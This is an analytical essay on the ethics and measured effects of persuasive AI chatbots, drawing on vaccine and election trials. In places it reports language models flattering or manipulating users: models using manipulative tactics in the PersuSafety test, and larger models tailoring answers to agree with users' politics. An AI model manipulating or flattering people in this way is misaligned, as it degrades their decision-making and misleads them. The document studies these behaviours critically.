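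The principles are partly rules and partly warning signs. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander call them risk factors and say that the more of them a design violates, the more likely it is to be unethical. A design that violates one needs a closer look but isn't automatically unethical. In their example, a father who smokes a pack a day builds something to make his teenage son quit. He breaks the golden rule, since he wouldn't consent to be persuaded himself, but his son may still be better off.

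The guidelines are stricter about accuracy. One example is a bathroom scale that tells a teenage girl she weighs less than she does, to protect her from an eating disorder. The motive and intended outcome are both good, but the guidelines still rule out the lie. People rarely expect machines to deceive them, and a girl who found out might stop trusting any persuasive technology. A reviewer therefore can't just count violations, because a false statement is worse than a little hypocrisy. However, the guidelines don't include a way to weigh violations against each other, and the exception to the disclosure principle could excuse a great deal of secrecy.

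### What discourse ethics adds

Discourse ethics, developed by the philosophers Jürgen Habermas and Karl-Otto Apel, judges communication by whether it aims at understanding and whether speakers can back it with reasons. According to Habermas, anyone who makes a serious statement implicitly claims that it is comprehensible, true, sincere and legitimate in the situation. In *Moralische Maschinen*, a talk given in German, Spahn (2011) argued that a device that sends its users messages is also communicating, so its designers should respect the same four claims. He developed the guidelines further in *And lead us (not) into persuasion* (2012).

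His main example is a Honda dashboard that glowed green while the driver saved fuel, turned blue when she braked or accelerated too hard, and grew plants on its display to reward economical driving. Comprehensibility means that she has to understand the colours at a glance. A vaccine chatbot can explain more, but it fails the same test if it answers a worried father in the language of a medical journal.

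The requirement to be truthful is clearest for figures. An electricity meter should report what a household used, even though an exaggerated number would probably save more energy. Spahn finds praise harder to judge. If an on-screen character cheers "Super!" at your electricity use, somebody has decided what counts as super, and you can't check their standard. Chatbots constantly give this kind of praise. One that tells a mother she is "making a wise choice" by booking a vaccination presents its sponsor's opinion as a compliment.

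Machines can't be sincere, so Spahn applies the claim of truthfulness to the people who design, make or deploy them. Users must be able to trust that the persuasion is in their interest. Half-truths and exaggerations often work well, but he thinks they are hard to reconcile with this requirement.

Legitimacy is about whether persuasion is the right means at all. A government that wants to save energy could leave households alone, urge them to use less, or ban old-fashioned light bulbs. Spahn concedes that circumstances vary too much for a general rule and that designers will need other ethical principles to decide.

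He also borrows Habermas's distinction between communicative and strategic rationality. Nickel and Spahn, in *Trust, Discourse Ethics, and Persuasive Technology*, explain it as a difference in how people treat one another. In communicative exchanges, each side can weigh and answer the other's reasons, and either might change its mind. Someone acting strategically looks for whatever will get the other person to behave as desired, whether or not that person agrees. A road sign communicates in only one direction, which is harmless because it just informs. One-way communication becomes a problem when its purpose is to change behaviour, because the recipient can't object.

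Spahn lists three ways to compensate for this. Designers can try to anticipate what users value, which is demanding. They can involve users in the design process, which takes time and money. Or they can let users change the technology, for example by turning the persuasion off or choosing how often it reminds them and how forceful it is. Nickel and Spahn prefer the last option because no designer can foresee how every user will balance competing values, and because people learn to trust one another partly by saying what they expect and seeing whether the other person adapts.

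Designers can now easily let users control how a chatbot tries to persuade them, which was hard to build in 2011. For example, a designer can instruct the chatbot to obey when a parent types "just give me the numbers" or "stop reminding me". The expert and nurse roles in the Chinese HPV chatbot were reworked after 20 parents had tried them.

### Voluntariness and the TARES test

In *The voluntariness of persuasive technology*, Smids considers whether people change voluntarily to be the most important question. A reviewer should check whether any outside influence controls the user, through coercion or manipulation, and whether the user acts intentionally. If a mother books an appointment by tapping a button she thought was for "more information", the booking fails the second check because she didn't decide to book, even though nobody threatened her.

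Smids's thesis, *Toward a Philosophy and Ethics of Persuasive Technology*, draws on a psychological model with two routes to persuasion. On the central route, people think about the arguments. On the peripheral route, they rely on cues such as whether the speaker seems likeable. On this account, persuasion must leave the central route open, though people needn't take it. A warm chatbot is therefore acceptable as long as anyone who wants to examine the reasons can do so. This is a sensible minimum, but a chatbot can meet it while promoting a terrible cause.

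Baker and Martinson developed the TARES test in 2001 for professional persuaders such as advertisers. According to Page Center's *The TARES Test*, the letters stand for the truthfulness of the message, the authenticity of the persuader, respect for the person being persuaded, the equity of the appeal, and social responsibility for the common good. University of Minnesota Libraries' *Chapter 3*, from a communication textbook, explains social responsibility through questions such as whether only the communicator benefits while others are made worse off. It describes equity as a level playing field. A chatbot that draws on thousands of studies to argue with a tired parent doesn't meet that standard unless it also helps her find opposing evidence and arguments.

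The test has already been useful in public health. Lee and Cheng, in *Assessing the TARES as an Ethical Model for Antismoking Ads*, applied it to 826 television ads from a collection held by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the ads generally scored highly. An ad is finished before anyone sees it and is the same for every viewer, but a chatbot's replies vary between conversations, so a reviewer can score only a sample of them. Transcripts also can't show whether the health department believes what its chatbot writes, so the reviewer has to ask the department in order to judge authenticity.

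### Guidelines for language models

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024), by a team mostly from Google DeepMind, argues that language models create new risks because they can adjust to each reply, shift someone's views over a long conversation in steps too small to notice, and produce far more text than people can review.

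They separate harm caused by the outcome of persuasion from harm caused by the process. If an AI persuades someone to eat more healthily and that person develops an eating disorder, this is an outcome harm, even if every argument was sound. Process harm is damage to a person's ability to decide, and it occurs even if the decision turns out well. In their view, manipulation always causes process harm and rational persuasion never does. They concentrate on process because nearly everyone objects to manipulation, while outcomes depend heavily on the individual. For example, counting calories may help one user but endanger another who is already underweight.

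Their definition of manipulative output covers text that is likely to convince people by exploiting their biases or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade their decision-making. It doesn't mention anyone's intention, so it suits a system whose designer never sees most of the messages. They then rank six mechanisms by risk of process harm. The examples here are adapted to vaccination and voting.

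| Risk | Mechanism | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | Deception and lack of transparency | Claiming to be a doctor |
| Higher | Manipulative strategies | Exaggerating a danger, or warning that friends will disapprove |
| Intermediate | Anthropomorphism | Using a human name and professing feelings |
| Intermediate | Trust and rapport | Flattering the voter or agreeing with whatever he thinks |
| Intermediate | Alteration of the choice environment | Mentioning only the favourable facts |
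| Lower | Personalisation | Choosing arguments that fit the parent's concerns |

This ordering is presented as inexact and open to challenge. Selective facts seem to deserve a higher place, at least in health. Brown's argument about one-sided health information suggests that an omission can mislead a mother who relies on a chatbot for her facts as badly as a lie can. Personalisation does little harm by itself, but it makes other tactics more effective, as when a chatbot frightens someone it has identified as anxious.

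El-Sayed and colleagues recommend several precautions. Designers can write instructions that forbid particular tactics, hire testers to provoke the chatbot into using those tactics, and use a second model to flag them. After release, designers can monitor the system and give users a way to report problems. El-Sayed and colleagues consider instructions easy to add and worth using, but unreliable because nobody can be sure that a model will follow them.

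*Enhancing Persuasive Dialogue Agents by Synthesizing Cross-Disciplinary Communication Strategies* (2026) favours chatbots with explicit persuasion strategies, because designers could then add filters that block some of those strategies. It also recommends starting from a model that has had extensive safety training. That recommendation seems optimistic, since the paper also cites PersuSafety, a 2025 test in which most language models used manipulative tactics.

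*A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising* (Casserini, 2026) looked for guidance on human-like language, such as "I" and expressions of feeling. Most of the literature warned of risks, but little of it linked measured effects to concrete advice. A designer who wants to know whether the nurse may tell a parent "I'm worried about her" will have to test it. *Algorithmic seduction*, which is about marketing to consumers, proposes judging AI persuasion by whether people keep the psychological capacities they need to choose for themselves. A ticked consent box doesn't meet that standard if the person can no longer easily resist or reconsider.

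### Where the verdicts differ

Suppose a county health department's chatbot begins a conversation with a mother by saying who runs it and that the department wants children vaccinated. A form she filled in shows that she worries about side effects, so the chatbot starts there, in a warm tone and with accurate figures, including those for rare serious reactions. It adds, truthfully, that most parents in the county have had their children vaccinated. The department doesn't keep her replies.

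A state senate candidate's chatbot also says whom it works for. The party's voter file shows that a voter has children, so the chatbot tells him about the candidate's plan for school funding. Everything it says is true. It is instructed not to bring up the candidate's vote to close two rural schools, though it will answer accurately if he asks about it. It sends the campaign a summary of every conversation.

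| Framework | Vaccine chatbot | Campaign chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander | Acceptable once it mentions the form | Acceptable once it mentions the voter file, if the summaries survive scrutiny |
| Spahn | Largely acceptable | Fails on truthfulness |
| Smids | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| TARES | Passes | Doubtful on truthfulness and equity |
| El-Sayed and colleagues | One possible higher-risk tactic | One intermediate-risk tactic |

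Under the 1999 principles, designers should disclose their methods as well as their motives. Both chatbots disclose their sponsors, but neither explains how it picked its topic. A sentence such as "You told us you were worried about side effects, so I'll start there" would fix this.

The frameworks disagree about the campaign's silence on the school closures. A rule against misinforming people doesn't clearly forbid it, because the chatbot has said nothing false. Under discourse ethics it is plainly strategic communication, since the campaign leaves the vote out only because it might lose support by mentioning it. Applied strictly, this standard would condemn nearly every campaign leaflet. But Spahn notes that discourse ethics can allow other kinds of influence if people have agreed through a rational process on when to permit them, as parliaments do when they make laws. Democracies have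 agreed to let candidates argue one-sidedly and rely on opponents to supply the rest. That agreement allows a campaign to leave out an embarrassing vote but not to lie about it.

The vaccine chatbot does worst under the framework written for language models. That framework, by El-Sayed and colleagues, classifies statements about what most other people do as social conformity pressure, which is in its higher-risk group. It would be odd to reject the chatbot for this, because the mother can check the county's vaccination rate, and it gives her some evidence of what other parents concluded. The framework's definition supports distinguishing this from telling her that her friends would be ashamed of her, since output counts as manipulative only if it is likely to degrade someone's decision-making. Designers can best use the list to decide which replies to read carefully.

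False claims, threats or hidden control should each be enough for a reviewer to reject either chatbot. The health department should also have to give a complete picture, but that requirement should apply only loosely to a campaign that has said which side it supports.

### Why a partisan passes the golden rule

The golden rule, that designers should persuade people only of what they would consent to be persuaded of themselves, excludes hypocrites but not sincere people, whatever they believe. An official who promotes a vaccine he refused for his own children would violate it, as would a consultant who writes messages for a candidate he privately thinks unfit. The candidate's staff would pass, since they already intend to vote for her, and so would an anti-vaccine group that persuades people to refuse vaccines.

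Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander support the rule with an idea from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*. Rawls asked what principles people would agree to from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their wealth, sex or ethnicity. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander suggest that someone who didn't know whether she would be the persuader or the person persuaded would want the persuasion to benefit both.

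The veil of ignorance repairs part of the rule. Behind the veil, a campaign worker doesn't know which party she supports, so she can't approve a chatbot on the ground that it backs the right candidate and has to choose a standard that covers both parties' chatbots. She would probably allow open and truthful persuasion, since she might be a candidate who needs to reach voters or a voter who wants to hear from candidates. She would forbid chatbots that pose as neutral, because she might be the person they fool.

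But the veil of ignorance can't show whether persuading people to vote for a particular candidate is a good aim. A campaign chatbot also can't guarantee that both the campaign and the voter will benefit. For example, a voter loses if he is persuaded to support a candidate who then closes his daughter's school. However, the general practice of letting all candidates make their case could benefit everyone.

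The veil of ignorance helps more with vaccination. Rawls allowed people behind it to know general facts about the world, so they would know what HPV does and how rarely the vaccine causes serious harm. They might also turn out to be the daughter. A chatbot that openly argues for the vaccine does well on this test, and one that argues against it does badly. The anti-vaccine group will reply that its opponents have the facts wrong. Settling that dispute requires evidence about the vaccine, which a thought experiment can't provide.

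A campaign can apply the idea by swapping the candidates' names in the chatbot's instructions and asking its staff whether they would accept a rival sending that chatbot to the campaign's supporters. If they would object to a tactic, the campaign should remove it. Some of the people asked should be ordinary voters, because two ruthless campaigns might accept each other's tricks.

### How much of Linder's objection survives

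Linder (2014), in *Are Persuasive Technologies Really Able to Communicate*, argued that discourse ethics suits only a few persuasive strategies, because persuasive technology mostly offers no reasons or arguments. He had a point about the technology of the time. For example, a small plant displayed on a car's dashboard gives the driver no argument to dispute.

A user can dispute what a chatbot tells her. If it cites a study, she can ask how many people took part, and if she thinks the answer is weak, she can say so and get a reply. Linder's objection, taken as a claim about what machines can produce, no longer holds for chatbots built on language models.

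It is less clear that the arguments themselves persuade people. In *I understand your perspective*, Dönmez and Falenska (2026) applied Habermas's theory to language models. They had three models write counterarguments to posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. Software then scored the texts for nine social functions, including conveying knowledge, offering support and signalling trust. Almost every model-written text signalled trust, often with an opening such as "I understand your perspective". Among the human comments that had earned a delta, trust was the second least common of the nine functions.

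People recruited online judged the models' arguments more likely to change the poster's view in 83% of cases. That doesn't prove that the friendly phrases made the difference, because the judges rated whole texts and were predicting someone else's reaction. The models, which included GPT-3.5, are also several generations old. But the result gives designers a good reason to test how much of the effect comes from the arguments themselves, by giving some users the normal replies and others the same arguments without the reassurance.

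Even if they were, a deeper part of the objection would remain. Nickel and Spahn hold that an exchange is communicative only if either side could be convinced, and in a conversation with the chatbot only the user can be. A mother with a good objection may get the chatbot to write "that's a fair point", but it is still following instructions to persuade her, and the department that wrote them may never learn what she said.

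Habermas also proposed rules for speakers, and *May Stakeholders be Involved in Design Without Informed Consent* applies two of them to design. Speakers may assert only what they really believe, and they may not contradict themselves. Whether or not a language model has beliefs, its sponsor does, so the chatbot should give only reasons that the sponsor accepts. The rule against contradiction becomes harder to enforce when one chatbot holds thousands of private conversations. It might tell a retired nurse that a candidate will protect hospital budgets and tell a shop owner that the same candidate will cut spending in every area. Neither voter would notice the conflict, but a campaign could find it by comparing transcripts on the same topic.

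Sponsors can restore some of the missing openness by having people read the objections. A health department could review the common ones every week, correct its material when parents are right, and publicly report what it changed. Campaign vendors already record what voters care about. A candidate who sometimes changed her position in response to those records would be listening to voters rather than using the records strategically, only to find a better pitch.

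Linder also argued that discourse ethics must consider the designer's intentions and reasons, and that this often conflicts with the purpose of persuasion. The conflict remains for any sponsor that would be embarrassed to show users its chatbot's instructions. Sehgal and colleagues published theirs, which shows that the conflict can be avoided.

### Responsibility for messages nobody wrote

Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander deny that a machine can be to blame for what it does. If a slot machine entices people to gamble away their savings, the fault lies with those who made it and those who bought it, along with the gamblers. Their rules for the designer's share come to this:

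| Outcome | If ethical | If unethical |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | Praiseworthy | At fault |
| Unintended but reasonably predictable | Not responsible | At fault |
| Unintended and not reasonably predictable | Not responsible | Not responsible |

A designer can predict the sort of thing a language model will write without predicting the exact words, so unpredictable wording alone doesn't put an output in the bottom row. Given the PersuSafety results, anyone who instructs a model to be as persuasive as possible should expect some manipulation unless testing shows otherwise. Designers are also responsible for accidental errors, such as a wrong figure, because these are predictable too. The accuracy principle doesn't obviously cover such errors, since it forbids misinforming people in order to persuade them.

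Rare faults also become predictable when a chatbot has enough conversations. Suppose it invents a frightening story in one conversation out of 10,000. Any given voter is very unlikely to see it, but it would probably happen two or three times in the 20,000 to 30,000 conversations that Vector Political reported. Reading transcripts is a poor way to find such a fault, because a reviewer would need to read about 30,000 randomly chosen conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example. For a fault that occurs in one conversation out of 100, about 300 would be enough. A sensible designer therefore reads a few hundred conversations, uses software to search the rest, and makes it easy for users to complain, knowing that a fault can't be called unpredictable after the first confirmed complaint.

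A chatbot's message may involve several organisations, such as the company that trained the model, the vendor that wrote its instructions and the campaign that paid for the service, and each could blame the others. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander hold that everyone involved in persuasion is normally fully accountable for the result, and they insist that programmers shouldn't be "mercenaries" who build whatever a client wants. Holding everyone fully accountable stops them from passing the blame along, but it doesn't show who should fix what. It seems reasonable for the model's developer to answer for tendencies that testing would have revealed, the vendor for the instructions and the monitoring, and the campaign for its aim and for keeping the chatbot running after complaints.

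The guidelines also hold the persuaded person accountable, using the example of a woman who is talked into murder. Unlike that woman, who knew what she was doing, a mother who refuses a vaccine because a chatbot gave her a false figure is misinformed. It would be unfair to blame her for relying on the figure if she had no reason to doubt it.

Holding designers responsible for so much might deter a cautious health department but not a reckless campaign. However, designers are responsible only for predictable outcomes, which should reassure the department. If it has tested its chatbot properly, it isn't at fault for a rare, unforeseeable harm.

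### When nobody meant to persuade

General assistants don't fit the older guidelines well, because those guidelines assume that somebody intends to change what a person does or thinks. *Behavior change beyond intervention* quotes B. J. Fogg, the psychologist who named the field, as defining persuasion as "an attempt to shape, reinforce, or change" how people behave, feel or think. Fogg recognised that the intention can come from the user, as it does when a voter has ChatGPT rank the candidates by her own criteria. But his definition doesn't cover a voter who only wants a bill explained and comes away with a new opinion of it, because nobody attempted to change her opinion.

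Dönmez and Falenska cite a 2024 study by Potter and colleagues in which likely voters changed their opinions after talking with a language model that nobody had prompted to persuade them. A reviewer applying the first two of the 1999 principles would look for an intended outcome or a motive and find neither.

One solution is to drop intention from the definition. *Persuasive Technology and computational manipulation* cites a later definition by Kampik and colleagues, which covers any system that actively influences what people do, whether or not this serves its users. This includes general assistants, but also car navigation and many other systems that need no ethical review. Examining what the assistant writes, as El-Sayed and colleagues do, is more practical. A developer can check its answers about elections for false claims, flattery and slanted selection of information without showing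 that anyone wanted to sway a vote.

Giving someone an accurate answer wrongs nobody, even if it changes their vote. But a developer can reasonably be expected to look for a consistent slant across millions of conversations, because no single voter could detect it. The obvious way to check is to ask the assistant the same political questions many times and measure which side its answers favour on average.

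A test of average political slant would miss an assistant that agrees with everybody. El-Sayed and colleagues cite 2023 research that found larger models were more inclined to adjust their answers to the user's opinions, on politics as well as arithmetic. An assistant that sides with whichever party the user supports can have an average slant of zero, yet it leaves both Democrats and Republicans more certain of what they already thought. To detect this, the developer has to ask each question as a supporter of one party and then as a supporter of the other, and compare the answers.

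## Estimating how much a chatbot changes minds and behaviour

A chatbot that follows every guideline may still change almost nobody's behaviour. The size of its effect matters ethically for two reasons. A health department that justifies persuasion by the cancers it prevents has to show that its chatbot leads to more vaccinations than a leaflet would. A campaign's chatbot gives the campaign some power over an election, and the number of votes it changes is one measure of that power.

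Sponsors have to use the same estimate of a chatbot's influence when they claim benefits and when they assess risks. A vendor can't promise candidates that its chatbot wins close races and then assure regulators that it hardly influences anyone. A small effect wouldn't excuse deception, because lying to someone wrongs them even if they ignore the lie. But a small effect would weaken the sponsor's case for running other risks, such as giving wrong answers or storing private conversations.

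### A trial that counted bookings

The best evidence that a vaccine chatbot changes what parents do comes from the trial by Hou and colleagues in Shanghai and Anhui. In early 2024, they randomly assigned 180 middle-school classes to two groups of 90. Parents in one group could use the chatbot for two weeks, and coordinators sent them the link every four days. Parents in the other group got only the usual local promotion of the HPV vaccine. At the start, none of their daughters in either group had received the vaccine or had an appointment for it.

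After two weeks, 92 of the 1,294 parents in the chatbot group (7.1%) had booked a vaccination for their daughter or taken her to get one, compared with 25 of 1,377 (1.8%) in the other group. Only 17 girls in the chatbot group and one in the other had been vaccinated by then. The researchers checked vaccinations against official records but relied on parents' reports for the bookings. They counted bookings because many parents wanted the version that protects against nine types of HPV, which often meant waiting six months or longer.

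The chatbot also led more parents to consult a health professional about the vaccine (49.1%, against 17.6% in the other group). Yet it had no measurable effect on parents' stated willingness to vaccinate, which fell slightly in both groups, from 74.3% to 70.9% with the chatbot and from 72.1% to 68.1% without it. Since nearly three-quarters of the parents were willing from the start, the chatbot may mostly have helped them act on that willingness.

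Of the parents who talked with the warm "nurse", 9.6% booked or vaccinated, compared with 5.2% of those who used only the "expert". This is weak evidence that warmth made the difference, because parents chose which one to talk to, and those who chose the nurse may have differed in other ways.

### How many conversations per extra vaccination?

To estimate how many parents it would have to offer the chatbot to for one extra booking or vaccination, a health department can divide 1 by the difference between the two groups' rates. Here the difference is 7.11% minus 1.82%, which is 5.29 percentage points, or 0.0529, and 1 ÷ 0.0529 is about 19 parents. This number changes a lot depending on what counts as success.

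| What counts as success | Chatbot | Usual promotion | Parents offered the chatbot per extra success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking or vaccination | 7.1% | 1.8% | 19 |
| The same, if every parent who dropped out did neither | 5.7% | 1.5% | 23 |
| Vaccination, if parents keep half of the bookings | 4.2% | 0.9% | 31 |
| Vaccination within the two weeks | 1.3% | 0.1% | 81 |

About 81% of the parents offered the chatbot definitely talked with it, typically in a single session. If the chatbot influenced only those parents, one extra vaccination takes between about 15 conversations (from 19 offers), if parents keep every booking, and about 65 (from 81 offers), if they keep none.

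Both ends of that range are uncertain. Parents from the same class tended to act alike, so the estimate is less precise than the sample size suggests. Allowing for this, the figure of 19 could plausibly be anything from 13 to 36. The figure of 81 is based on just 18 girls. The reminders may also explain part of the effect, as Hou and colleagues acknowledge, because only the chatbot group received a link every four days. On the other hand, the initial survey may have made parents in both groups think about the vaccine, which would hide part of the chatbot's effect.

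An extra conversation costs very little, so even 65 might be good value. But that depends on whether something simpler would have worked as well, and this trial compared the chatbot only with the usual promotion.

### Two trials in which official materials did as well

Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials*, using the HPV chatbot whose instructions they had published. In spring 2025 they randomly assigned 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom to four groups. One group got no message. Another spent at least three minutes reading their own government's material on the vaccine. The other two talked with the chatbot for three minutes, one using the standard version and the other using the version that gave short, conversational replies. Parents then rated how likely they were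 to vaccinate their child within 12 months, on a scale from 0 to 100.

The researchers reported the results as Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two groups' averages by the typical spread of people's answers. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. Compared with no message, the official material had an effect of 0.53, the standard chatbot 0.48 and the conversational chatbot 0.33. After 45 days, neither chatbot had a detectable effect on intention, while the official material still had a modest effect. None of the three increased the number of parents who said they had vaccinated their child.

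An earlier preprint, *Conversations with AI Chatbots Increase Short-Term Vaccine Intentions But Do Not Outperform* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025), gives more detail from an analysis of 930 parents. The official text was only 589–680 words long. Parents found the standard chatbot more empathetic and spent an average of 70 seconds longer with it, but they rated both chatbots' messages as less effective than the official text. Neither the chatbots nor the text led more American parents to click on a link for booking a vaccination at a pharmacy.

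*Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents' HPV Vaccine Intent* reports a larger US trial that also found no clearly better approach. In October 2025, researchers recruited 7,368 Americans who had an unvaccinated child of the right age or no children yet, excluding anyone already fairly sure to vaccinate. Participants discussed the vaccine with GPT-4 Turbo, read a brochure from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), or chatted with the AI about something unrelated.

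Compared with the unrelated chat, the vaccine conversation raised intentions to vaccinate by 9.7 points out of 100 for sons and 7.7 for daughters. The brochure raised them by 8.0 and 5.5, and the differences between the chatbot and the brochure could be due to chance. The chatbot produced more changes of over 30 points. That would be important if it held up, but the researchers only looked for it after the trial, so it needs to be tested again.

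Sehgal and colleagues report that the chatbot beat the brochure by about 4 points in an earlier version of this research. Participants in that version had to spend only one minute on the brochure but talked with the chatbot for twelve minutes on average. Some of the chatbot's apparent advantage may have come from the extra time spent thinking about the vaccine.

### Why the vaccine trials disagree

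The three trials conflict less than their headlines suggest. The chatbots changed at least one outcome in every trial when compared with no added message. They showed no clear advantage over a good official text that people read in the two trials that made that comparison.

The parents' starting points probably explain much of why bookings rose in China without any change in willingness, while intentions rose in the West without any change in vaccination. Fewer than 5% of Chinese girls aged 9–14 had received the vaccine, so many willing parents had not yet acted. In the United States, about 60% of adolescents had already received it, and the parents of the rest were more reluctant. Parents in Sehgal and colleagues' preprint began with an average intention of 28 out of 100. A three-minute chat might raise that to 38 without leading many of them to have their children vaccinated.

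The Chinese chatbot could also tell parents about prices and clinics, and parents could return to it over two weeks. Sehgal and colleagues add that people in China trust AI more than twice as much as people in the three Western countries. They suggest that high prices and short supply in China might help explain the larger effect there. Hou and colleagues think that these obstacles instead reduced their chatbot's effect. That seems more likely, since a parent who has to pay and then wait months has more reasons to give up.

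The Western trial was too small to reliably detect an increase like the one in China, so it doesn't prove that chatbots can't increase vaccination. In China, vaccination within two weeks rose by 1.2 percentage points. If Sehgal and colleagues had split their 1,297 parents equally, each group would have had about 324, and an increase of that size would have meant about four more vaccinated children in a group. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in vaccination from 2% to 3%, a trial needs about 3,800 parents in each group. Still, information alone may have little effect. Sehgal and colleagues cite an analysis of 88 randomised trials in which giving people information or correcting misinformation had no detectable effect on vaccination rates.

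A health department should have to show that its chatbot does something a leaflet can't. If the two persuade equally well, the leaflet is safer, because officials can check all of it beforehand and it doesn't record a parent's worries. The best reason to use the chatbot would then be that it can answer unusual questions at any hour.

### Why points on a preference scale aren't votes

Election experiments usually ask people how strongly they prefer one candidate. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), 2,306 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages before the 2024 presidential election with an AI randomly assigned to argue for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Participants rated their preference from 0 (strongly for Harris) to 100 (strongly for Trump) before and after the conversation. Those who got the pro-Trump AI ended up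 2.9 points closer to Trump than those who got the pro-Harris one. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* highlights a larger figure, a shift of 3.9 points towards Harris among likely Trump voters.

An average shift of 3.9 points among likely Trump voters doesn't show how many of them switched sides. If each of them moved by exactly 3.9 points, votes would change only among the few who were already close to the middle. Someone who moved from 90 to 86 would still vote for Trump. But the same average could come from about four people in a hundred moving from 100 to 0, which would change four votes.

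Lin and colleagues therefore also asked whom people would vote for if the election were held that day. They ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, where the effects were larger. The Canadian and Polish figures here are for the standard version of the AI, which could use facts and evidence.

| Election | Participants | Gap on the 100-point scale | Gap in stated votes, in percentage points |
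|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 2,306 | 2.9 | Harris 3.1, Trump 2.2 |
| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | 10.0 | Carney 8.4, Poilievre 9.8 |
| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | 9.9 | Trzaskowski 9.5, Nawrocki 6.3 |

The gap on the scale and the gap in stated votes are similar in size, but the ratio between them isn't fixed. In Poland, a 9.9-point gap on the scale corresponded to a gap in stated votes of 9.5 points for one candidate and 6.3 points for the other.

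All of these gaps also compare people who talked with rival chatbots, so they combine the effects of both. The change in support from before to after the conversation is a better guide to what a campaign's own chatbot would do, though a rough one, since some people might have changed their answers anyway. Stated support for Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points among people who talked with the pro-Harris AI, and support for Trump rose by 1.4 points among those who talked with the pro-Trump AI. In Canada, support for Mark Carney rose by 5.0 points among people who talked with the AI arguing for him.

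For comparison, *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) puts the realistic effect of political advertising at less than one percentage point of the vote. This comparison somewhat overstates chatbots' advantage, because many people barely notice an advertisement, whereas Lin and colleagues' participants had agreed to a conversation and had to type replies.

People with weaker opinions moved much further. Lin and colleagues also tested persuasion on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Among 193 people without strong views on it, those who talked with an AI arguing for the measure ended up 22.7 points more supportive than those whose AI argued against it. A campaign for an obscure office or an unfamiliar ballot question might therefore gain more from each conversation than a presidential campaign.

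More than a month after the US experiment, about a third of the average shift on the scale remained, based on tracking each person's change. When the researchers compared the two groups again, the difference in preference was no longer statistically significant. Fewer people took part in the follow-up, so a small lasting effect would have been hard to detect.

### AI against professional persuaders

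The power a chatbot gives a campaign also depends on whom it replaces. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared current AI models with several kinds of human persuader in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, then discussed it by text for about 14 minutes without being told whether their partner was human. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

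The AI models raised agreement by about 13 to 14 points more than the non-political chat. Members of the public managed 4.7 points and professional canvassers 6.9. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, managed 8.3, even though they had helped choose the topics and prepared for about eight hours.

In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by about 21 pence.

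Most of these effects wore off. Among 2,782 people contacted again 5 to 10 months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. Participants in the charity experiment got a new bonus about four and a half months later, and by then neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on their donations.

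The AI also lost its advantage over the debaters, who had by then been specially coached, when the researchers limited it to replies of about 50 words at human typing speed. A campaign whose chatbot sends short texts may therefore persuade no more people per conversation than skilled volunteers would. Its advantage would be that it can hold more conversations.

### Votes from 25,000 conversations

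Suppose a campaign's chatbot holds 25,000 text conversations, each with a different person. Vector Political reported roughly that many conversations. Estimating the votes gained requires four assumptions: how many of these people vote, how much a conversation changes stated support in an experiment, how much of that effect carries over to real texting, and how much remains on election day.

| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
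|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the 25,000 who vote | 60% | 75% | 90% |
| Gain in an experiment, in percentage points | 2.1 | 2.1 | 5.0 |
| Share of that gain in real texting | A quarter | Half | All |
| Share remaining on election day | 14% | Half | All |
| **Extra votes** | **11** | **98** | **1,125** |

The middle estimate is 25,000 × 0.75 × 0.021 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 98. The gains come from the pro-Harris and pro-Carney chatbots. About half of people's shifts towards voting for Harris remained after a month, and 14% of the AI's effect in the British policy experiments remained after 5 to 10 months. The shares for turnout and real texting are guesses.

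A vote taken from the opponent changes the margin by two, so 98 extra votes could change it by nearly 200. That might decide a close race for a state legislature. A change of that size wouldn't have overturned George W. Bush's 537-vote win in Florida, but the high estimate would have. If the opponent runs a similar chatbot, that could cancel much of the gain.

The estimates differ by a factor of about 100, mainly because they use different assumptions about how much of the effect carries over to real texting and how long it lasts. A vendor that promises a candidate a certain number of votes should be able to state its assumptions about both. Regulators shouldn't rely on either the low or the high estimate until someone has measured the size and duration of the effect in a real campaign.

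### When changed minds don't predict action

The vote estimates assume that people do what they say they will. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested actions directly in two experiments with 14,779 UK adults. An AI spent about seven minutes trying to get some participants to sign a real petition, on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or the treatment of pigs, while a comparison group talked with an AI about a neutral topic. Participants counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive updates.

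The AI increased petition signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. It also led people to give more of their bonus to the organisation behind the petition, but only about 8 pence more on average.

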